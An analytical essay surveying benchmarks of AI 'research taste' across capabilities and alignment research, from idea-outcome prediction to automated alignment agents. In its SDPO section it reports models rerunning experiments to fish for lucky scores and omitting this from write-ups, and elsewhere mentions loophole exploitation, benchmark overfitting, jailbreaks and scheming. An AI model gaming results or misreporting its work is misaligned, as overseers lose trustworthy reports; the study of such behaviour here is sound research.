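A researcher with good taste can sometimes tell that an idea will fail before spending a month on it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill with pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. They removed the results and asked which idea would do better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The papers report which idea did better, so the grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

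Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well as guessing, even with a tool that found and summarized related papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it the same tool. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time.

Twenty-five experts in language-processing research judged 45 difficult pairs from their own topics, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance, while the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were in, averaged only 60%.

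The gap between 64.4% and 48.9% is seven pairs out of 45, so its size is uncertain. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and they would presumably think longer before committing months of their own work. On the other hand, the scoring was strict for the models. Each model saw every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and got credit only if it picked the right idea both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, so the untrained models may have been slightly better than their scores near 50% suggest.

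A predictor could also do well on published papers just by picking the newer idea, since authors usually publish a new method because it beat the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished research projects, in which people had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this result is encouraging but weak.

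A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), achieved similar accuracy with a much smaller model. The researchers collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. When they trained the model to explain its reasoning before answering, accuracy was 71.35%. Wen and colleagues had also found that their system predicted best when it answered without an explanation. The explanations don't seem to include everything these models learn from past results.

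The 77.1% is easier to achieve than it looks. Mule and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores, although researchers often have to choose between ideas that are about equally good. They also compared methods from different papers. Wen and colleagues avoided such comparisons because one paper's method may win through better settings or data preparation. Mule and colleagues divided the ideas from each period at random between training and testing, so the main test doesn't require the model to predict the future. However, they also built a separate test from newer papers in other fields, and report that the skill carried over.

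Both studies suggest that this part of taste can improve quickly without a more capable model if there are enough past results to train on. In the AI Futures Model, taste depends only on effective compute, but here a small trained model beat a far more capable untrained one.

A better predictor helps more when there are more ideas to choose from. Suppose a team has two ideas, tests the more promising one first, and can stop as soon as it has tested the better one. It needs 1.51 experiments on average with the experts' accuracy and 1.36 with the trained system's, a saving of 10%. Now suppose the team has 16 ideas and picks one through four rounds of pairwise comparisons. If every comparison is as accurate as in the study, the best idea survives all four rounds 17% of the time with the system and 6% with the experts, a difference of about a factor of three. AI systems can produce hundreds of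 ideas, so they would often be in the second situation.

### Comparing ideas with what the field did next

Most research ideas have no recorded head-to-head result, so some tests instead use other researchers' reactions, such as citations. In a small test from December 2025, researchers ranked 38 papers on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) by how quickly the papers had gathered citations. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, then compared short descriptions of the ideas two at a time. The resulting rankings had little correlation with the citation ranking, whether the models were asked which project to pursue or which paper had gathered citations faster.

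This is weak evidence of bad taste, because citations are a poor measure of an idea's quality. A paper can gather them because its authors are famous, because it came out a month before a rival, or because it introduced a dataset that everyone needs to cite, and the description of an idea contains none of this. The sample also left out every paper with fewer than 20 citations, so the test didn't measure whether the models can recognize an unsuccessful idea.

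*IdeaTaste* instead compares AI proposals with what a whole research community published the following year. The AI agents could search a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals based on it. A language model then compared the proposals with papers from 2026 on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A match on something rare, such as the plan, counted for more.

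Human researchers don't match one another closely either. For papers on machine-learning systems, other papers from 2026 covered only 13.6% of the weighted points. The benchmark uses this overlap between people as the human level. Across all models and fields, the AI proposals reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the choice of literature to cite. Making the groups of agents up to 17 times larger helped little, and their results leveled off well below the human level.

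Some of the gap may be unrelated to taste. Researchers who published in 2026 could react to the same new models and surprising results from early that year, which made their papers more alike. The agents couldn't look any of this up. Four of the six models were trained late enough that they may have seen some of the 2026 papers, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models. The gap may also be partly because several of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were built to be cheap.

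Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, was the oldest of the models, yet it reached 44% of the human level on ideas when the agents working on machine-learning systems could read one another's earlier proposals. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite both reached 17% under the same condition. The score probably partly rewards ordinary proposals, which are the most likely to resemble somebody's paper. This seems more likely than Llama 4 Scout having more than twice the taste of models released after it.

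Most papers in any year are minor, and many follow a fashion, so resembling them is weak evidence of good taste. The IdeaTaste researchers tested whether the unusual proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked by having experts compare proposals with real papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper. So most of the unusual proposals were probably weaker. But the experts in Wen and colleagues' study predicted success no better than chance, so expert ratings aren't conclusive evidence.

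### Choosing the next step in a real investigation

Anthropic has tested a more everyday kind of judgment, using its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour during an open-ended session, such as an attempt to find out why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

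Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when its researchers chose badly, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview had better judgment than they did. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20%.

Combining the two results gives an estimate of how Mythos Preview would do overall. Assuming the 20% also applies to Mythos Preview, it would win about 33% of the time if 30% of researchers' choices are detours and the rest are strong. It would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the choices were detours, which seems unlikely for professional researchers.

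An AI with this record could still be useful to a researcher who recognized most of its bad suggestions. If it suggested something different at every step, following it blindly would replace many good choices with worse ones, but this researcher could ignore most of the bad suggestions and still avoid some detours. The AI Futures Model leaves out this complementarity between human and AI taste.

The judging is less reliable than in the prediction studies. Nobody carried out Claude's proposals, so the judge could see the problems that arose on the path actually taken but not those that Claude's proposals might have caused. This probably favors Claude. Anthropic treats the change from 51% to 64% as more informative than either number because every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

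### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI had to invent a new method and make it work. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and was asked to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

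On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, and Owen (2026) puts its share at 2% in the full report.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its write-up. In TasteVal, models rarely repeated experiments to check whether an improvement was real, whereas here they repeated them to get a lucky result. A company that used such results would have to check every one, and the time spent checking would reduce the value of the AI's work.

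Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better, but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So part of the gap comes from failing to get a good idea to work, not only from lacking one. Fable 5.1's decision to give up was still a failure of taste, because it took a few bad results as evidence against a method that works.

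The test has no baseline for a typical human researcher, so its percentages are not taste multipliers, and 15% doesn't mean "a seventh of a human's taste". Epoch AI picked SDPO because it had succeeded. Other researchers were presumably looking for better training methods at the same time, and many of them must have found less or nothing. A typical human researcher given the same task and the same 3,000 hours might also have produced a method that fell far short of SDPO. The test covers only one invention.

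AI does better when the target is narrower. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Of the three models tested, Fable 5 did best and contributed new ideas, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made marginal changes. Fable 5 also led in exploiting loopholes in the rules.

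### Working on an open question

In SDPO's case, the models at least had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions with no such score. The questions came from two unpublished conference papers, whose authors supplied them. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would any submission.

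Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing a set of crashing servers. They also started well, with hypotheses similar to those the human authors had first considered. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, took the negative results as final and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

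The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later complained about. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data. Kirgis and colleagues think this was partly because the serious criticisms were listed among many trivial ones and the agents treated them all alike. If AI can recognize bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, companies could use the reviews to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

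Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, two of the researchers add that their well-known position in the debate over self-improving AI could have influenced their work. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them to guard against this. These biases could have lowered a score by one or two points, but they probably don't explain why even the agents' own reviewer rejected the papers. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

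### Why the results differ so much

Both TasteVal and the study by Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8. In TasteVal, it needed only slightly more computing time than the best human experts to reach the same results. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, it wrote two papers that no good conference would accept. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the tests rather than the model's age.

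| Test | Problem | Feedback for the AI | Judged by | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Given | Fast | Measured score | Newest models ahead of the experts |
| Wen and colleagues | Given, with two ideas | None | Measured results | Ahead of experts, after training |
| Mule and colleagues | Given, with two ideas | None | Measured results | 77% accuracy, after training |
| Ranking by citations | Given, with two ideas | None | Other researchers' attention | Little or no skill |
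| *IdeaTaste* | Open within a field | None | Resemblance to later papers | 18% of the human level on ideas |
| Anthropic's next steps | Given, next step open | None | AI opinion with hindsight | 64% wins over weak human choices, about 20% over strong ones |
| Owen and Bye | Given, method open | Fast | Measured score | At most 15% of a successful method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Broad question, the rest open | Slow and unclear | Expert opinion | Two rejections |

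AI does best when somebody else has narrowed the choice, either to two ideas or to a problem that known methods can solve. Fast feedback helps, but it isn't enough, because the models in Epoch AI's test could measure their progress and still invented nothing useful. In tests based on opinion or resemblance, a good idea can score poorly because it is unfamiliar. But Epoch AI's test used measured results, so the gap isn't only a matter of opinion.

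The tests also use different human baselines. Wen and colleagues compared AI with people who had a few minutes to answer. Epoch AI compared it with an invention that worked. Kirgis and colleagues compared it with the standard of a leading conference, on questions that had taken the original authors months. A forecaster who wants a multiplier relative to the median researcher should therefore expect a smaller gap on open-ended work than the last two rows suggest, though nobody has measured that gap.

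How much the open-ended results matter for capabilities research depends on how much of that research is open-ended. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, TasteVal resembles most of the work. In their essay, Kirgis's colleagues accept that AI will bring fast progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but doubt that this adds up to explosive progress in general. Kirgis and colleagues themselves say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research.

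A forecaster can represent this uncertainty by splitting the taste multiplier into two factors. Suppose an AI gets 2.3 times as much as a human from each experiment within a given direction, roughly Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal, but chooses directions that are only 0.3 times as valuable as a human's. The 0.3 is a guess. If the AI does everything, its overall multiplier is 2.3 × 0.3, or about 0.7. If people choose the directions and the AI does the rest, the multiplier stays at 2.3, as long as they can find good directions fast enough to keep the AI busy.

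## Measuring taste on alignment research

Most tests so far measure taste in capabilities research or in machine learning generally. There is less evidence on alignment research, and it is more mixed. AI does poorly at matching experienced researchers' judgment of which projects are worth doing, but it does very well on alignment problems for which people have already defined a score.

### Choosing between research proposals

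*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can tell good ideas for AI safety research from weak ones. A model reads two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. This task is close to choosing which problem to work on, a skill that TasteVal leaves out.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 earlier proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. The model inferred a question that might have prompted each one, such as why defenses against malicious instructions pass their tests and then fail in use. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and a series of mostly automatic filters kept the best three. With 45 questions, this gave 135 proposals of about 250 words each.

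Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, scored each one from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher), and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. About half the scores were 1 or 2, and only 2% were 5, even though the filters had already removed 77 of every 80 proposals.

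Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. But when researchers said they were strongly confident after a discussion, others who hadn't taken part in it agreed with them 68% of the time.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident judgments. They kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The estimate is indirect because most pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

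They tested 19 models, including these:

| Model | Agreement with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% |

Each score has a margin of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 is narrowly above chance, and the other models' scores are consistent with guessing. Even Fable 5's result may be partly luck. If all 19 models had guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, their scores would have varied about as much as they did, and the best would probably have reached about 60%.

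Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 has real skill. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs that combined proposals from different questions, it got 69% right when shown the original questions and 61% without them. Researchers agreed on these pairs 76% of the time.

On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5's accuracy was only 31%. A score that far below chance suggests it was using the wrong criterion. The researchers and the models were told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often relied on this in their explanations. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

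The models also gave too little weight to novelty. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which of two proposals was more novel, the answers correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences but hardly at all with the models' own. The models mostly chose whichever proposal they rated more important. So they seem to have some of the information needed to predict the researchers' choices, and better instructions or training might close part of the gap.

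The size of the gap also depends on a few proposals. Four of the 50 proposals each appear in ten pairs. Without the pairs that include those four, 52 remain, on which Fable 5 scores 62% and researchers score about 70%.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also tested AI proposals in a real competition. They had an AI write 40, picked the best two, and entered them among the human proposals for the fellowship. The judges didn't know that AI had written these two. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Ranking 37th is respectable for an AI, but humans had to select from 40 attempts to get that result.

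### What disagreement between experts does to the measurement

TasteVal uses a program to measure whether an experiment worked. TASTE instead treats one confident researcher's preference as the correct answer, so any error in that preference lowers the score of an AI with good taste.

A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability q, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

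agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. An AI with perfect taste would then match the labels in only 87% of pairs, because the other labels are wrong. Fable 5 matches 60% of the labels, which would mean that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. The true gap between the researchers and Fable 5 would be 23 points (87% against 64%) instead of 17. For the researchers' first impressions, with 53% agreement, the same formula gives an accuracy of only 62%.

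The model assumes that researchers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. All ten researchers came from two organizations in the same field, and probably share some opinions about which topics are promising. Shared mistakes raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. They would also make the benchmark penalize an AI that correctly disagreed with the field. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so TASTE partly measures how well an AI predicts their preferences.

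Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 37% of cases, more time or clearer writing could fix the cause, such as a misread proposal or an earlier paper that one researcher didn't know. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, but others concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

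A further 21% came from different priorities. One researcher might prefer a simple first step that is sure to produce a result, while another considers it too unoriginal to be worth four months. No experiment can show which of them is right. Using a taste multiplier means assuming that everyone would value the same result roughly equally, which is reasonable when the goal is to train a model more cheaply. In alignment research, two forecasters with different priorities could correctly assign different multipliers to the same AI.

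### What the gap in accuracy is worth

To use a result like TASTE's, a forecaster has to convert accuracy into research value. This requires an assumption about how much ideas differ. Suppose their values follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, so that an idea one standard deviation above the median is worth 2.7 times the median idea. If someone draws two ideas at random, the better one is on average worth 1.52 times the mean and the worse one 0.48 times. A judge who picks the better one with probability p therefore gets:

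value relative to a random pick = 1 + (2p − 1) × 0.52

This is 1.10 with 60% accuracy and 1.28 with 77%, so the less accurate judge gets about 14% less value from the same number of projects. Given Fable 5's margin of error, the shortfall could be from 6% to 22%. If the true accuracies are 64% and 87%, as in the model of disagreement, the shortfall is 17%. It also grows if ideas differ more in value, reaching about 20% with a log standard deviation of 2.

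The calculation also assumes that mistakes are equally likely whether the two ideas are close in value or far apart. And it applies accuracies from TASTE to random pairs, although Baig and colleagues selected pairs with a clear favorite. Both people and AI would probably be less accurate on random pairs, and nobody knows whose accuracy would fall more.

As with predicting results, accuracy matters more when there are more ideas to choose from. Suppose that a judge gives each idea a score made up of its true log value plus random error, then picks the idea with the highest score. The error is just large enough for the judge to be right about 60% or 77% of random pairs:

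| Ideas to choose from | Value with 60% accuracy | Value with 77% accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.40 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.56 | 2.65 | 41% |
| 100 | 2.09 | 5.24 | 60% |

The values are again relative to a random pick. The first row differs from the earlier result because both judges in this version mostly make mistakes between nearly equal ideas, so their mistakes matter less.

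The last row is the most relevant to an AI workforce, but the AI doesn't have to make the choice by itself. The researchers in TASTE spent about six minutes on each proposal before discussing it, so one person could read a hundred in ten hours, which is little time compared with a project of several months. But the researchers hardly agreed in their first impressions, so a company that wanted the higher accuracy would also need researchers to discuss the proposals.

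### Predicting a paper's missing experiments

A small July 2026 test of experimental taste in alignment research used four recent alignment papers, with every finding hidden except each paper's main one. Seven models tried to propose the missing experiments. An AI judge counted a hidden experiment as found if a proposal varied the same thing and measured it in a similar way.

With 64 proposals per paper, GPT-5.5 found an average of 21 of the 36 hidden experiments, Fable 5 found 16, and the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 19. As in TASTE, newer models weren't clearly better. Results varied widely by paper. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another.

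The difficult paper showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples can pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful examples. The same researchers later studied inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to behave badly during training so that it won't misbehave without that instruction. None of the models made this connection. Even after the testers revealed one of these findings, no model proposed the two most distant ones.

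The models suggested some sensible experiments that the authors hadn't run, such as asking an outsider to discover what triggers the bad behavior, but got no credit for them. The number of attempts also matters, because finding 16 experiments with 256 proposals is much less impressive if someone has to run all 256.

The original write-up claimed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had memorized one of the papers, and excluded their results from that paper's combined total. Another researcher objected that this was impossible. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper, and Sonnet 4.6's training data ended even earlier. The testers had relied on the models' own reports of whether they recognized the text. They admitted the error and ran a new check, in which no model could name any of the paper's authors from its title. The critic thought they should have checked whether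 the models remembered the findings instead.

The mistake doesn't overturn the results, and the critic doubted that the models had memorized any of the four papers. The critic was more concerned that the test used so few papers and runs, and that better instructions might have improved the models' results. Without a human baseline, the test can't show whether finding 16 or 21 experiments is good or bad.

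### Alignment problems with a score

Two Anthropic projects gave AI agents alignment problems on which the agents could measure their own progress. The first was the April 2026 project on training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four known methods, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

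The agents' methods were less reliable on other data and models. Their best method also worked on math and coding data, but another worked on math and failed on code. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues adapted one of the leading methods to a larger model and Anthropic's training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this to ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its scores and tried again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

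An agent's score on a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, if training raises a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8 and a perfect result is 1, the agent scores 0.5. Each problem has three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues take the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero on the whole problem.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents eventually beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. These are the other four:

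| Problem | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

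Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't equal. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers look rather good when judged by value per experiment. Five agents experimented for more than 14 hours before they beat the best of seven untested human ideas about jailbreaks. The study shows that AI with fast feedback outperforms people without it, but not which would get more out of the same experiments.

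The agents were much cheaper, though. Each used about $4 of model time an hour, so a team of five needed about $130 on average to overtake the best human idea, not counting the cost of the chips. A single human idea cost up to $1,200.

On all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on a separate benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvement held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents conversations to provoke bad behavior and another rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The trained models did better on almost every problem.

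However, a higher benchmark score didn't always mean a safer model. For deception, Chen and colleagues found that the original model averaged 7.5 in the audit. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it only to 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. At least on these two problems, the mid-ranked methods helped about as much as the winning ones.

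In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap in an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This trial is more relevant to plans for using AI to align its successors, but it covers only problems that the audit can detect.

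### Whether the agents needed human direction

After the April project, the newsletter Import AI (2026) argued that the real question was when machines could effectively propose their own research directions. In that project, agents that each started with a different, loosely worded direction progressed faster and finished higher than agents given none, which soon converged on a few similar methods.

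Chen and colleagues tested this again by giving 30 runs a researcher's idea to start from and letting another 30 choose their own approach. Both groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents in a team a different human idea. The team tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the final score was no better.

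The newer model may need less help, or the problems may be easier to approach because all ten have an established literature. The kind of help also differed, since a loose direction leaves an agent more freedom than a finished proposal. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that if only final results count, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". That is plausible when an agent can try everything, but in both projects people chose the problem.

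### Why AI can do well on scores and badly on proposals

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55% on TASTE, which is close to guessing, yet its agents beat the researchers' ideas on all seven problems. The two results are compatible because experiments can replace judgment when they are easy to run. In the earlier example, a judge with 60% accuracy who picks one idea out of 100 gets about twice the value of a random pick. If the same judge could test all 100 and measure each result accurately, the best would be worth about eight times a random pick, no matter how bad the judge's first guesses were.

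The agents in the scored projects were close to this situation because each attempt took about half an hour of training. A TASTE proposal describes four months of work for two people, so testing a hundred would take almost 67 years of human labor. Somebody therefore has to choose among proposals before seeing any results. AI could do the work faster, but a company would still need a way to tell which projects had succeeded.

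People had also supplied much of the taste in advance by deciding what to measure. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−12%). Requiring progress on several benchmarks at once prevented this. In a larger run on ten problems together, the highest-scoring method, at 48, made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed the check for excessive refusals scored 22. People had thought of that check beforehand, and without it the agents would have selected a much less useful model.

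The projects also rewarded different kinds of ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' attempts followed the same published approach, which was enough to beat the researchers. The researchers in TASTE, however, tended to prefer novel proposals. An AI that is very good at improving known methods would therefore do well on the sycophancy project but badly in TASTE.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests the same models on matched capabilities and alignment tasks. Opus 5 beats human experts on TasteVal and is near chance on TASTE. This could reflect a large gap between the two fields, but it could also be because the benchmarks test different parts of taste or grade them differently.

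Evidence from capabilities research suggests that the field isn't the whole explanation. In *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals for machine-learning research also fell well short of human ones. Conversely, the scored alignment projects show that AI can make fast progress on at least some alignment problems when it gets quick feedback, but they don't provide a taste multiplier to compare with TasteVal's.

A matched test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could repeat TASTE with proposals for making models more capable, using the same filters and discussions, and raters with similar experience. They could also add alignment problems to TasteVal and give human experts the same 40 hours of computing time as the models. If Opus 5 also scored near chance on capabilities proposals, its TASTE score would reflect a general weakness at choosing problems and wouldn't be evidence of a lag in alignment.

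## Whether alignment taste should be expected to lag

Without a matched test, a forecaster has to judge from indirect evidence whether AI's taste in alignment research will lag behind its taste in capabilities research. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on automating safety research, gives two common reasons to expect a lag: researchers can't safely test their techniques on a superintelligent AI, and alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs, which are probably harder to get from an AI than routine science. The essay still argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields.

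### What AI can learn taste from

Developers can train an AI most easily on tasks they can grade automatically. In capabilities research, they can change the training method and measure whether the new model performs better. Thousands of such results can serve as training data for taste, as they did for the models that learned to predict which of two ideas would work. Alignment researchers often ask questions they can't answer this way. To find out whether a test detects deception, for example, they need to know what the tested model believes and intends, as Baig and colleagues point out. Other questions concern systems that nobody has built yet.

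The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that this problem affects only part of alignment research. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, a measurement shows whether the work succeeded. Capabilities research has a lot of this, but so does alignment research, for instance when the goal is to make a model flatter its users less often.
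- In normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but they can test the answers against more data or check them with mathematics.
- In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are examples.

The third kind is defined by the lack of a way to check the work. The other two can also require original thinking. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

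Carlsmith puts much of today's alignment research in the second group. One of his examples is a study in which language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. He thinks such work may even be easier to evaluate than biology, because researchers can inspect and alter the whole model and repeat experiments at computer speed. These experiments also often need less compute than capabilities research. But he puts safety cases, threat models and proposals that nobody can test yet in the third group, where people have a poor record of settling disagreements.

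He also expects other fields to create demand for the missing judgment. A company that wants AI to find new cancer treatments needs it to recognize a promising experiment long before anyone knows the result. Capabilities research needs this judgment too, because it involves interpreting data and choosing between hypotheses as well as raising scores. If developers solve the problem for these fields, the solution will probably help with alignment.

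This is a good reason to expect AI to acquire alignment taste eventually, but it may not happen soon enough. Carlsmith notes that companies might automate capabilities research first and leave biology until most of the rapid progress is over. Or they might get good judgment in hard-to-grade fields only as a side effect of training much more powerful AI on measurable tasks. Either way, taste in alignment would arrive after taste in capabilities.

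Developers could instead train AI on experts' opinions. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried a version of this with about 300 real proposals for alignment projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a plan for the first experiment of each project, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the expert, grading the plans and explaining the grades. Training Haiku directly on around 100,000 of the expert's grades raised its average grade by 18 points. Ye and Benton then trained a weaker grader to imitate the expert's written explanations, and updated it with fresh feedback as Haiku improved. This produced the same gain with a tenth as many grades from the expert.

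Ten thousand grades is still a lot to ask of human experts, who would need 5,000 hours at half an hour each. They would also disagree with each other more than a single model disagrees with itself, since the researchers in TASTE hardly agreed before discussing the proposals. Nobody ran the planned experiments, so Haiku learned to write plans that Opus 4.5 graded highly, which may not be better plans. When Haiku trained against the weaker grader without updates, its plans improved at first, but within a few hundred steps the expert's grades began to fall.

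### Mistakes that nobody catches

A second argument for treating alignment differently concerns what happens when research is wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The paper assumes that the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work. At each step, people and AI produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimated risk is low, the company deploys that AI and uses it to help assess its successor.

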